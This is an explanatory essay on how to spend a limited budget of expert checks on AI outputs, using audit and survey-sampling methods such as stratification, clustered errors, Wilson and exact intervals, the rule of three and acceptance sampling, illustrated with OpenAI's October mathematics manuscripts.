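# How to spend a fixed budget of expert checks on AI outputs

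## The problem of scarce expert checks

Allocating expert checks means deciding which of an AI system's outputs a trusted person should examine when there are more than anyone can read. An output is one piece of work that a person can judge right or wrong, such as an answer, a document, a code change, or an action by an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself). An expert check is a trusted person's examination of one output, and the budget is the fixed number of checks, or of expert hours, available. The problem is older than AI, and much of the theory comes from survey statisticians, financial auditors and tax offices, who have long had to pick a few items out of many.

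### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by an internal model, on 372 open problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, according to the company's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. From that figure, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimated in *On mass-produced math* that each result was cheap to produce, at $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. It listed 63% of the 372 in the release as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

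The next day the company withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch traced the withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*, 2026). By 10 October another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level.

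A computer could check part of the release. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI model can write a proof precisely enough for a program to verify every step. Around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language. The three withdrawn papers came with no Lean code.

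That leaves roughly 400 manuscripts without any code. Suppose a careful reading takes one specialist a week, though a major proof can take months. Reading all 400 would then take about eight years of one specialist's time. Some papers also matter more than others because other results depend on them. One 62-page manuscript, on whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release, which were still unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. An error in either result could invalidate the manuscript, just as the sign error did elsewhere. This is a reason to start with the papers that others rely on. But the same few readers are also needed to check the papers most likely to be wrong, and to read some at random to learn how good the whole collection is.

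The papers with code need some human attention too. Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the one in the paper. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 satisfies the equation and the formal statement is false. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this at once. Other cases take longer to check. In November, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond the standard library. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did.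 In some cases the code covers only intermediate results, so a reader who relied on the label "comes with Lean code" would have left the main theorem unchecked.

### Why checks are scarcer than outputs

Mathematicians had too much to read long before models began writing manuscripts. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians rely on papers by people they know and on journals they trust. A model-written manuscript that a company posts in an online repository comes from neither a familiar author nor a journal. OpenAI had run into the same difficulty in February, when it tried an internal model on the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. It wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such work is hard to establish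 without expert review.

AI changes the ratio between the cost of producing a result and the cost of checking it. A week of a mathematician's time costs more than the top of the price range for producing a result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic theory on this difference. In this theory, the cost to automate a task falls exponentially because computing power and accumulated knowledge keep growing. The cost to verify the result falls much more slowly or not at all, because it depends on human time, on experience that people gain by doing the work, and on how long mistakes take to show up. The result is a growing set of tasks that machines can do cheaply but people cannot afford to verify, which the paper calls the "Runaway Risk Zone". A firm in that zone has a reason to deploy unverified work anyway, since it keeps the gains while much of the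 harm falls on others.

They also predict that the supply of experts will shrink, because junior staff become experts by doing routine work, which automation takes away. As evidence that verification already matters, they point to the first AI products to spread widely, which handled chat, images and short pieces of code that users can verify in seconds.

The theory assumes that total human time is fixed, that verification will keep requiring human attention, and that AI cannot simply take over the verifying, because a model that checks another model may share its blind spots and so produce false confidence. The second assumption matters most, and it looks weakest in mathematics. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that recent AI lets mathematicians formally verify their own papers, and gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can follow.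 OpenAI has promised further formal proofs as it obtains them. So verification in mathematics is getting easier too, and much of the remaining human work is reading statements and definitions rather than whole proofs.

This doesn't generalise to most AI outputs. Lean works because a theorem has an exact statement, and most AI outputs don't have one. No formal language lets a program prove that a summary of a patient's history leaves out nothing important, or that a legal memo gives sound advice. Catalini and colleagues theorise about where costs are heading but don't measure them, and the speed of the second curve probably differs a great deal between fields. But a planner who has to spend a budget this month needs only the present ratio, which is bad for work that no program can verify.

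You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, put the ratio into a formula. Their subject is the review of scientific papers, but the arithmetic fits any stream of claims. Let R be the number of claims that arrive in a given period, C the cost of one decisive check and B the checking capacity in that period. The share of claims that get a check is then

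q = min(1, B / (R × C)).

A conference that receives 1,000 papers, needs 10 hours for each check and has 2,000 reviewer hours can check one paper in five. If authors with AI tools send in 2,000 papers, the share drops to one in ten. You et al. adjust the cost of a check, C, for how decisive its evidence is by dividing the raw cost by a number κ between 0 and 1. A one-hour check that is only a quarter as decisive as a full check therefore has the same C as a full check that takes four hours.

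They go on to ask how closely the scores that papers receive follow their true quality. A paper that gets a check receives a score equal to its true value, and every other paper receives a cheap judgement that contains random error. If r is the variance of that error divided by the variance of true quality, the correlation between score and truth is

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r).

If r = 1, cheap judgements contain as much noise as signal, and the correlation with no checks is 0.707. Checking 2% of the papers raises it to 0.714. (The formula blends the two kinds of score for every paper. If each paper gets one kind or the other, the second figure is 0.711.) Correcting 2% of the scores does almost nothing for the other 98%, so a small budget is useful only if the checks go to the outputs where they matter most or support a conclusion about the outputs that nobody read.

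The model assumes that the papers to be checked come up at random, so its formula gives the number of checks but not which papers should get them.

### The vocabulary of sampling

Drawing conclusions about unread outputs is the business of survey sampling, and a few of its terms are indispensable.

The population is the full set of outputs that someone wants to know about, such as all 722 manuscripts or everything a customer-service system wrote in March. The sample is the part that experts check. The error rate is the share of the population that is wrong. Knowing it exactly would require checking every output, so the planner estimates it from the sample.

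An estimated error rate can differ from the true rate because of sampling variation or bias. Suppose 4.3% of the outputs in a large population are wrong. One random sample of 200 might contain six errors and the next eleven, giving estimates of 3% and 5.5%. The standard error measures this variation as the typical distance between an estimate and the average estimate over many repeated samples. It shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is the distance between that average and the true rate, and more checks of the same kind do not reduce it. If experts check only outputs that look suspicious, the error rate among those outputs will probably be higher than the rate in the whole population.

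An automatic judge is a model that is inexpensive enough to run on every output but sometimes scores them wrongly. The score might be a probability that the output is correct. Because the judge scores the whole population, the average of its scores has no sampling error, but it can be heavily biased. A judge that misses a certain kind of mistake will miss it across the whole population. Judge scores are therefore useful for deciding which outputs experts should check, but risky as a replacement for those checks.

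The last term is the inclusion probability, the chance that a given output gets a check. The planner fixes it before anyone looks at results. If 200 checks go at random to 10,000 outputs, every output has an inclusion probability of 2%, and each error that an expert finds stands for 50 in the population. The planner can also give some outputs a higher chance, such as 20%, and an error found among those stands for only five. The planner needs to know each output's chance, and every chance needs to be above zero, because errors in outputs that can't be chosen for a check will never appear in the sample, however many there are.

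The October manuscripts show the problem with counting errors when each paper's chance of being checked is unknown. Three withdrawals and 14 repairs make 17 papers with known defects, or 2.4% of 722. This is not a reliable estimate of the error rate, because the 17 did not come from a planned sample. Readers presumably opened the papers that interested them or that they were competent to judge, and some manuscripts may have had no outside reader. The true rate could be close to 2.4% or several times as high, and we can't tell which from the 17 cases alone.

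### An example with 10,000 outputs

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 AI outputs and a budget for 200 expert checks. Before sampling, the planner divides the outputs into three groups, called strata, for example by type of task or by judge score. Harm is the damage caused by an error that passes unchecked, measured in any fixed unit, such as hundreds of dollars.

| Stratum | Outputs | Error rate | Errors | Harm per error | Total harm |
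|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 1% | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| B | 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 10 | 1,500 |
| C | 500 | 40% | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 4.3% | 430 | – | 2,500 |

The population contains 430 errors, which would do 2,500 units of harm if nobody caught any of them. Stratum C holds 5% of the outputs and 47% of the errors, but it accounts for only 8% of the harm because each of its errors does little. It could represent internal drafts, which are often wrong but rarely important. Stratum B produces 60% of the harm from 15% of the outputs. Stratum A is nearly clean, but it is so large that it still contains 80 errors, which together do four times as much harm as the 200 in C.

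The error rates in the table are invented. A real planner could count the outputs in each stratum and might make a reasonable guess at the harm per error, but would not know the error rates, which the checks are at least partly meant to estimate. The problem is therefore partly circular, because the best way to spend the 200 checks depends on rates that only checks can reveal.

### Four families of answer

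Uniform spot checks give each of the 10,000 outputs the same 2% chance of being checked. Stratified sampling fixes the number of checks for each stratum in advance. Its best-known rule, Neyman allocation, assigns more checks to strata that are large or whose outcomes vary a lot. Selection by uncertainty favours individual outputs where the automatic judge's uncertainty is highest, either to improve a model (active learning) or to measure one (active testing). Harm-weighted checking prioritises outputs by how much harm an error would do and how likely the error is.

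## Setting the purpose and the unit of a check

The best way to use 200 expert checks depends on what they are for, so the planner has to decide that first. In the example of 10,000 outputs, using every check on stratum C would find about 80 errors, which would have done 80 units of harm. Using every check on B would find only about 20 errors, but those would have done 200 units of harm. Neither plan gives any information about A, so neither can produce an estimate of the overall error rate. Uniform sampling can, but it would find only eight or nine errors.

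### Six purposes

Most sampling theory assumes that the planner wants to estimate an error rate. The goal is then to minimise the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value. MSE equals the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias, so a slightly biased method can have a lower MSE than an unbiased one if its estimates vary much less from sample to sample.

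Certifying that the error rate is below a limit, say 5%, is a different task. An estimate of 4.3% that may be off by a point or two is useful for planning, but it isn't precise enough to certify that the rate is below 5%. The main concern in certification is the chance of passing a population that should fail. Auditors call this the risk of incorrect acceptance, and *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the US audit regulator PCAOB, separates it from the risk of incorrect rejection. An auditor who wrongly rejects an account will usually do more work and discover the mistake, losing mostly time, while an auditor who wrongly accepts one may never look at it again.

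Other planners want to catch errors and repair them before anyone acts on the output, so they should maximise the harm averted. They don't need to know the overall error rate to do this. If the expert catches every error in a checked output and the repair removes all of its harm, a check averts on average 0.1 units of harm in A, 1 unit in B and 0.4 units in C.

If an organisation uses checks to choose between several AI systems, it should maximise its chance of picking the best one, and it can tolerate poor estimates of the weak ones. If the checks are meant to improve a model, the experts' verdicts become training examples, and the goal is to make the model more accurate after training. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) defines active learning as trying to label whatever gives the greatest training benefit. The model probably learns little from outputs it already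 handles well, so a good training set can be a very unrepresentative sample. Checks can also deter a person or an AI system that would gain from doing bad work. The goal is then to minimise that gain, which can fall even if the checks find nothing.

### Better estimates, worse choices

Estimating how good each system is and choosing the best one are different goals, and an allocation of checks can help with one and hurt the other. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) replayed an evaluation of 19 question-answering systems that had all answered the same 1,000 questions. Human raters had already judged whether the evidence cited for each answer supported it, so the researchers knew the true ranking. In each replay, they revealed only 250 of these judgements per system.

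They used scores from an automatic judge to sort each system's answers into ten strata, then compared two ways of dividing the 250 checks among the strata. Proportional allocation gives each stratum checks in proportion to its size. The alternative gave more checks to strata where outcomes were expected to vary more, based on the judge scores.

The unequal quotas lowered the MSE for 13 of the 19 systems, but they led to the wrong system being picked as best three times as often, in 2.79% of replays against 0.93% with proportional quotas. A planner who looked only at accuracy would probably adopt the unequal quotas and miss this. With 100 checks per system, wrong picks rose to 14.21% with unequal quotas and 10.10% with proportional ones. With 350, both were below 1%.

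This is partly because the best system was one of the six whose estimates got worse, with its MSE rising by 51%. Which system ranks first depends mostly on the estimates for the leader and its closest rivals, but a count of improved systems gives all 19 equal weight.

Covariance, the tendency of two estimates to err in the same direction, also matters. For systems a and b, the variance of the estimated difference is

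Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b).

When experts check two systems on the same questions, a sample with too many hard questions makes both estimates too low but barely changes the difference between them. Liu and colleagues drew the questions for all systems from one shuffled list to get this benefit. With proportional quotas, the sample for every system is roughly the first quarter of the list. Unequal quotas go further down the list in some strata and less far in others, and they differ between systems, so the samples presumably overlap less. With unequal quotas, the average variance of a difference between two systems was about 12% higher, and lower covariance accounted for about 80% of that increase.

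For the winner against its two closest rivals, though, covariance accounted for only 9% and 22% of the rise, and most of the rest came from the variances of the individual estimates. The result also held when the researchers drew separate questions for each system. Proportional quotas then picked the best system in 98.04% of replays, and unequal quotas did so in 96.04%. Compared with separate questions, shared questions roughly halved the wrong picks under proportional quotas, from 1.96% of replays to 0.93%, with the same number of checks.

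This evidence comes from one set of systems, and the conflict isn't inevitable. A procedure that adjusted its quotas after a first batch of checks picked the best system in 99.40% of replays. But a planner can't assume that a method with a lower MSE will also be better at picking the best system.

If the purpose is to choose a system, the planner can also move checks between systems. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, check a few outputs from every system and then concentrate on the leaders. The planner first gives each place in the ranking a weight for how much it matters. If every system's scores vary by the same amount, the best number of checks for a system is proportional to the square root of its place's weight, so equal numbers are best only if every place matters equally. With weights of 1/rank², the second-placed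 system gets half as many checks as the first, and the tenth gets a tenth as many.

In simulations on 37 translation evaluations, this rule raised the rank correlation, weighted towards the top places, from 0.924 to 0.951. It ranked the systems at the bottom less precisely. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption of equal variance fails in practice, but WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, adopted a dynamic method of this kind in 2026.

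Choosing the right test items can also produce an equally good ranking of systems with about 70% of the usual number of human judgements, as Zouhar, Cui and Sachan found in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025). Several of their methods favour items on which the systems differ. An item that every system gets right doesn't help to rank them, but it belongs in an estimate of the error rate, so a sample chosen for ranking may give a misleading error rate.

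### Claims, answers, actions and sessions

The planner also has to decide what counts as one output. It could be a single claim, a whole answer, one action by an agent, or a session, meaning everything the agent does on one task.

The choice of unit changes the error rate. If 1% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about 10% of answers with ten claims contain at least one error. The coding agents in *Failure as a Process* (2026) took more than 63,000 steps in 1,794 sessions, or about 35 steps per session. If 1% of steps were wrong, again independently, about 30% of 35-step sessions would contain an error. The same work can therefore have an error rate of 1% per step and 30% per session, so an error rate means little without its unit. For most purposes, a sensible unit is the smallest piece of work that someone will accept or reject as a whole, such as an answer to a customer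 or a code change.

Checking a whole session takes a long time. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing automatic judges of agents, needed about 20 to 30 minutes per session. *MAADBench* (2026) describes a more thorough process in which one person spends 35 minutes on a session and four verification rounds add 20 minutes each, or 115 minutes in total. At these rates, 200 checks would take 67 to 383 hours.

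Smaller units cost less per check and show where the error lies, but their boundaries can be unclear. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports that text-annotation tools do not represent steps or tool calls, and presents software that turns an agent's records into an ordered list of steps. Even when steps are clear, people may disagree about which one went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of annotators looking for the cause of an agent's failure agreed on the responsible role 66.1% of the time but on the exact step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, the answers were more than 20 steps apart. So a planner who wants to know whether the work failed should usually check sessions, and pay for step-level verdicts only if someone will use them, for example to repair the work or train the model.

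### Errors that cluster

Outputs from the same session tend to be right or wrong together. An agent that misreads its task may carry the mistake through everything it does. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also describes how a model that has its own past errors in its context tends to make more. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes that research and says that letting the model reason before it answers removes this effect. Reasoning presumably helps less when the model misread the task at the start.

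Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between sessions. At ρ = 0, outputs from the same session are no more alike than outputs from different sessions, and at ρ = 1, the outputs in a session are either all right or all wrong. If 4.3% of outputs are wrong and ρ = 0.2, then once an expert finds an error, another output from the same session has about a 23% chance of being wrong too.

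If the planner picks sessions at random and checks m outputs in each, the variance of the estimated error rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the number of independent checks that would carry the same information. Suppose the 10,000 outputs come from 500 sessions of 20 outputs each. With ρ = 0.2, the planner could spread 200 checks in these ways:

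| Sessions | Outputs checked in each | Design effect | Equivalent independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 50 | 4 | 1.6 | 125 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.8 | 71 |
| 10 | 20 | 4.8 | 42 |

Checking 20 outputs in each of ten sessions therefore wastes almost four fifths of the budget, and the standard error is 2.2 times as large as with 200 independent checks. Checking more outputs from the same sessions hardly helps. The variance formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) implies that one session can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent checks, which is five here.

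Even 42 is an optimistic estimate, because ten sessions are too few to measure reliably how much sessions differ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) uses a further correction for small numbers of clusters, which would reduce the figure to about 31. In Anglin's simulations, with about 30 texts from each of 20 people, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 93.0% of the time with the design effect alone and 94.7% with the further correction added.

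The planner doesn't have to guess ρ once the results are in. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a clustered standard error that uses the checked outputs directly:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)].

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of checks, sᵢ is the score of output i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different outputs from the same session. If errors cluster, the products in the sum are mostly positive and the standard error grows. This method also needs many sessions. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters (here, sessions), below which the estimated standard errors tend to be too small.

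One output per session isn't always best, because an expert may need time to understand a session before judging anything in it. Let c₁ be the time to read into a session and c₂ the time to check each output. The number of outputs per session that gives the most information per hour is

m = √[(c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If an expert needs ten minutes to read in and two minutes for each check, and ρ = 0.2, then m is about 4.5. In 40 hours, experts could check one output in each of 200 sessions or five in each of 120. The second plan gives as much precision as 333 independent checks, compared with 200 for the first.

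All of this concerns estimation. If the purpose is repair, clustering of errors helps. An expert who has found one error should keep reading that session, since the next output there has a 23% chance of being wrong rather than 4.3%.

### Outputs that never reach the list

Experts can only check outputs on the list the planner samples from. The PCAOB warns auditors that a sample of recorded items can't reveal items that a company left out. To find unrecorded sales, an auditor has to start from another source, such as shipping documents. Similarly, if an AI agent takes an action without logging it, no sample from the log will contain that action, although the records of the system it acted on might.

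If a share w of the outputs is missing from the list, the average estimate differs from the truth by

w × (error rate on the list − error rate among the missing outputs).

Suppose stratum C consists of internal drafts that nobody logs. The list then holds 9,500 outputs with 230 errors, so the estimate will centre on 2.4% when the true rate is 4.3%. Extra checks from the same list won't remove this bias. The omission matters less to a planner who wants to avert harm, because the errors in C do little damage.

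Cleaning a dataset can also remove outputs. The public release of HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences between model answers, leaves out items on which annotators strongly disagreed. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody can now recover the original population. *Counsel* contains only sessions in which at least one automatic judge marked an error. Researchers can use it to test whether the judges' objections hold up, but not to measure how often all the judges missed an error.

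### Matching the allocation to the purpose

| Purpose | Type of allocation |
|---|---|
| Estimate an error rate | Proportional or Neyman allocation, spread over many sessions |
| Certify that it lies below a limit | A random sample from a complete list, plus a check of every output too important to leave to chance |
| Catch and repair errors | The highest expected harm first, with follow-up in sessions where an error has turned up |
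| Choose between systems | The same questions for every system, with more checks for the leading contenders |
| Improve a model | The outputs with the greatest expected training benefit |
| Deter bad work | Random checks that the producer can't predict, with some chance for every output |

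## Uniform spot checks

The simplest way to use 200 checks is to pick the outputs at random. The planner numbers the outputs from 1 to 10,000, has a computer draw random numbers until it has 200 different ones, and sends the outputs with those numbers to the experts. Every output has the same 2% chance of being checked, and every possible set of 200 is equally likely. The planner should save the numbered list and the random seed (the number that starts the generator) so that anyone can repeat the draw and see that nobody picked the sample by hand.

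Some planners instead take every 50th output from a random starting point. That also gives each output a 2% chance, but the sample can be skewed if the list has a regular pattern. AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American accountants' institute, describes a construction payroll made up of teams of ten, each with one crew leader. Taking every tenth name yields either all the leaders or none. Similarly, if every session in an AI log has 20 outputs, taking every 50th reaches only two of the 20 positions in a session, so the sample might contain no final answers.

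### What 200 checks can estimate

On average, the 200 checks fall on 160 outputs from A, 30 from B and 10 from C, and they find 8.6 errors. If p is the true error rate and n the number of checks, the standard error of the estimated rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.043 × 0.957/200) = 1.43 percentage points.

Halving it would take 800 checks, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of n.

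This formula assumes an infinite population, but the experts never check the same output twice, so each check leaves fewer outputs unknown. The finite-population correction accounts for this by multiplying the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the size of the population. Here the factor is 0.99, which lowers the standard error to 1.42 points. The correction matters only when the sample is a large share of the population. For one typical plan, AICPA gives a sample of 87 items from a population of 500, and 93 from a population of either 5,000 or 100,000. Checking a fixed 2% of outputs is therefore a poor rule. It would mean 10 checks for 500 outputs, which is far too few, and 20,000 for a million outputs, where 200 would be about as precise as they are here.

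None of this requires assumptions about where the errors are. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) treats the items as fixed and only the order in which someone examines them as random. The estimate is unbiased even if the automatic judge is useless and the planner's hunches are wrong, which makes a uniform sample easy to defend to an outsider. The planner can also use the sample to answer questions that nobody had in mind when drawing it, such as how often the outputs contain a wrong date.

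The drawback is that most of the checks go to A, where only one in a hundred finds an error. The sample averts 50 units of harm on average, compared with 200 if all the checks went to B. It also gives little information about small groups. With ten checks in C, the standard error of C's estimated error rate is more than 15 percentage points, which is one reason to fix the number of checks per stratum in advance.

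### Intervals at low error rates

A planner usually reports a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. The textbook formula is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the estimated rate replacing p in the standard error. If the experts find no errors, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting failures in model-written text, gives an example of the opposite case, in which 180 failures in 180 attempts produce an interval from 100% to 100%. The lower limit can also fall below zero, as it does when 200 checks find one, two or three errors.

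The problem also affects less extreme samples. In the running example, the textbook interval contains the true 4.3% in only about 93% of samples. In nine out of ten misses, the whole interval is too low, which makes the AI system look better than it is. Similarly, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that nominal 95% intervals from simulated evaluations of 100 questions contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

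They recommend the Wilson interval, or a simple Bayesian one. If p̂ is the error rate in the sample and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For nine errors in 200 checks, the Wilson interval runs from 2.4% to 8.3%, while the textbook interval runs from 1.6% to 7.4%. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval is slightly wider, at 2.1% to 8.4%. It excludes an error rate only if, at that rate, a count at least as extreme as the observed one would have less than a 2.5% chance. Anglin found that the exact interval almost always contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, while the Wilson interval usually contains it between 92.5% and 97.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide for everyday use. The extra width is probably worthwhile for certification, which is meant to provide a guarantee.

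### What a clean sample proves

When the experts find no errors at all, the bound is easy to derive. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

At any error rate above this bound, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have seen no complications in a series of operations and might think there is no risk.

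| Clean checks | Error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 24 | below 11.8% |
| 59 | below 5% |
| 200 | below 1.5% |
| 299 | below 1% |
| 2,995 | below 0.1% |

The first row comes from *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), in which experts reviewed 24 randomly chosen items that a model had extracted from clinical-trial documents and confirmed all of them. The researchers had already set aside the 40 items on which the model was least confident, and experts confirmed 35 of those. From these results, the researchers estimated that the data were about as accurate as fully manual annotation. That estimate may be right, but 24 checks that found no errors can't rule out an error rate of 11%, even among the items from which the random sample was drawn.

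A reported error rate of "0%" needs to include the number of checks. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that without that number and a rounding rule, readers can't tell whether the number of errors found was exactly zero.

The bound is also a worst case, so a planner who multiplies 1.5% by 10,000 and budgets for 150 repairs will probably have budgeted for too many. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such bounds can backfire when people reuse them in later decisions, and recommends combining the sample with what is already known about the rate.

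Rare failures are where uniform sampling does worst. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 outputs are catastrophic. Each has a 98% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that the experts see at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

The experts see none of the ten more than four times in five. They would need about 2,600 checks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and even then they would miss most of the ten.

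Public safety tests have the same limitation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Seven were large enough that a test with no failures would support a failure rate below 1%, but none could support a rate below 0.1%. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would pass all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT 73% of the time. If one failure in 1,000 is too many, the planner needs some way to choose which outputs to check. Auditors, for example, examine every item that is too large to leave to random selection.

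### The auditor's tolerable rate

Auditors routinely certify low error rates when they test a company's controls, such as a rule that a manager must sign every payment. Before sampling, the auditor sets a tolerable deviation rate, which is the highest rate of violations at which they would still rely on the control as planned. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less when the auditor wants to rely heavily on the control and has no other test of it, and 10% or more when other evidence is available. Its example for a 5% limit is a sample of 60 items with no deviations, which is one more item than the zero-error bound requires.

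Auditors usually tolerate more deviations from rules than actual errors, because a broken rule often does no damage. AICPA notes that a payment without a signature can still be correct and properly authorised. The 5% limit for financial records is meant for missing safeguards like this, so it may be too lax for AI answers that are plainly wrong.

Certification also takes many more checks when the true error rate isn't close to zero. In AICPA's tables, the upper limit for 200 checks is 4.6% after four errors and 5.2% after five, so a planner can certify "below 5%" only after finding four or fewer. The true rate in the running example is 4.3%, but 200 uniform checks would find four or fewer errors in only about one sample in 15. With 200 checks, the gap between 4.3% and 5% is only half a standard error. An 80% chance of certifying would take several thousand checks.

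### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Factories often need to decide whether to accept a batch rather than estimate its quality. H. F. Dodge and H. G. Romig developed acceptance sampling for products used in the Bell System, the American telephone network, in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) and *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941). An inspector examines n items at random and accepts the batch if no more than c of them are defective. Otherwise someone inspects the rest and replaces every defective item.

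A plan has to control two risks. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch whose defect rate is at the highest level the consumer will tolerate. The producer's risk is the chance that a batch of normal quality fails. Dodge and Romig give an example with batches of 1,000 items, a tolerated rate of 3%, a consumer's risk of 10% and a normal defect rate of 0.45%. These are three of the seven plans they compare:

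| Defects allowed | Sample size | Producer's risk | Average items inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 2 | 170 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 6 | 325 | under 0.1% | 325 |

All three plans protect the consumer equally well at the tolerated rate. The zero-defect plan has the smallest sample but requires the most checking overall, because it sends more than a quarter of ordinary batches to full inspection.

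Full inspection also limits the damage from bad batches. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives the average defect rate after inspection as P × p × (N − n)/N, where p is the defect rate on arrival and P is the chance of acceptance. For the plan that allows two defects, this average never exceeds about 0.7%, however bad the incoming batches are, because the worst ones nearly always fail and are fully inspected.

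A planner with 200 expert checks can't inspect the rest of a rejected batch, because nobody can read the other 9,800 outputs. Dodge and Romig let anyone inspect the remainder, and a buyer could send the batch back instead. For AI outputs, rejection would have to mean withholding the batch or producing it again with a better system. The planner should choose between these before the first check, because the consequences of rejecting a good batch determine how much producer's risk (the chance of rejecting one) is acceptable.

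### Stopping early without cheating

Checking 200 outputs is wasteful if the first 60 already settle the question. But a planner who looks at the results repeatedly and stops at the first good one gets several chances to pass. AICPA gives sample sizes for certifying a rate below 5% with a 10% risk of wrongly passing, both for a single fixed sample and for a plan in four steps:

| Errors allowed | Single fixed sample | Four-step plan |
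|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 50 |
| 1 | 77 | 101 |
| 2 | 105 | 152 |
| 3 | 132 | 203 |

Each fixed sample is valid if the planner chooses it in advance. If the planner instead goes down the column, extending the sample after each failure and stopping at the first row that passes, the chance of passing at a true error rate of exactly 5% is about 20%, twice the intended risk. The four-step plan requires more checks in every row, which keeps the total risk just under 10%. It ends in rejection as soon as a fourth error appears. At a true error rate of 0.5%, it needs 65 checks on average, compared with 77 for the fixed sample that allows one error.

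A confidence sequence lets the planner look at the results after every check and stop at any time, for any reason. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, built so that in 95% of samples all of them contain the true error rate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct one by giving every possible number of errors in the population a starting probability and updating these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each check. The interval leaves out any number whose probability has fallen to a twentieth of its starting value or less. Poor starting probabilities make the interval wider, but the true number still has at most a 5% chance of ever being left out.

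This freedom loosens the bound at low error rates. After 200 checks that find no errors, the sequence with equal starting probabilities rules out only error rates above about 4%, while a single planned look rules out those above 1.5%. Cruder methods give even looser bounds. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a margin that depends only on the number of checks and ignores the smaller variance when the error rate is near zero. This margin is still 12 percentage points after 200 checks.

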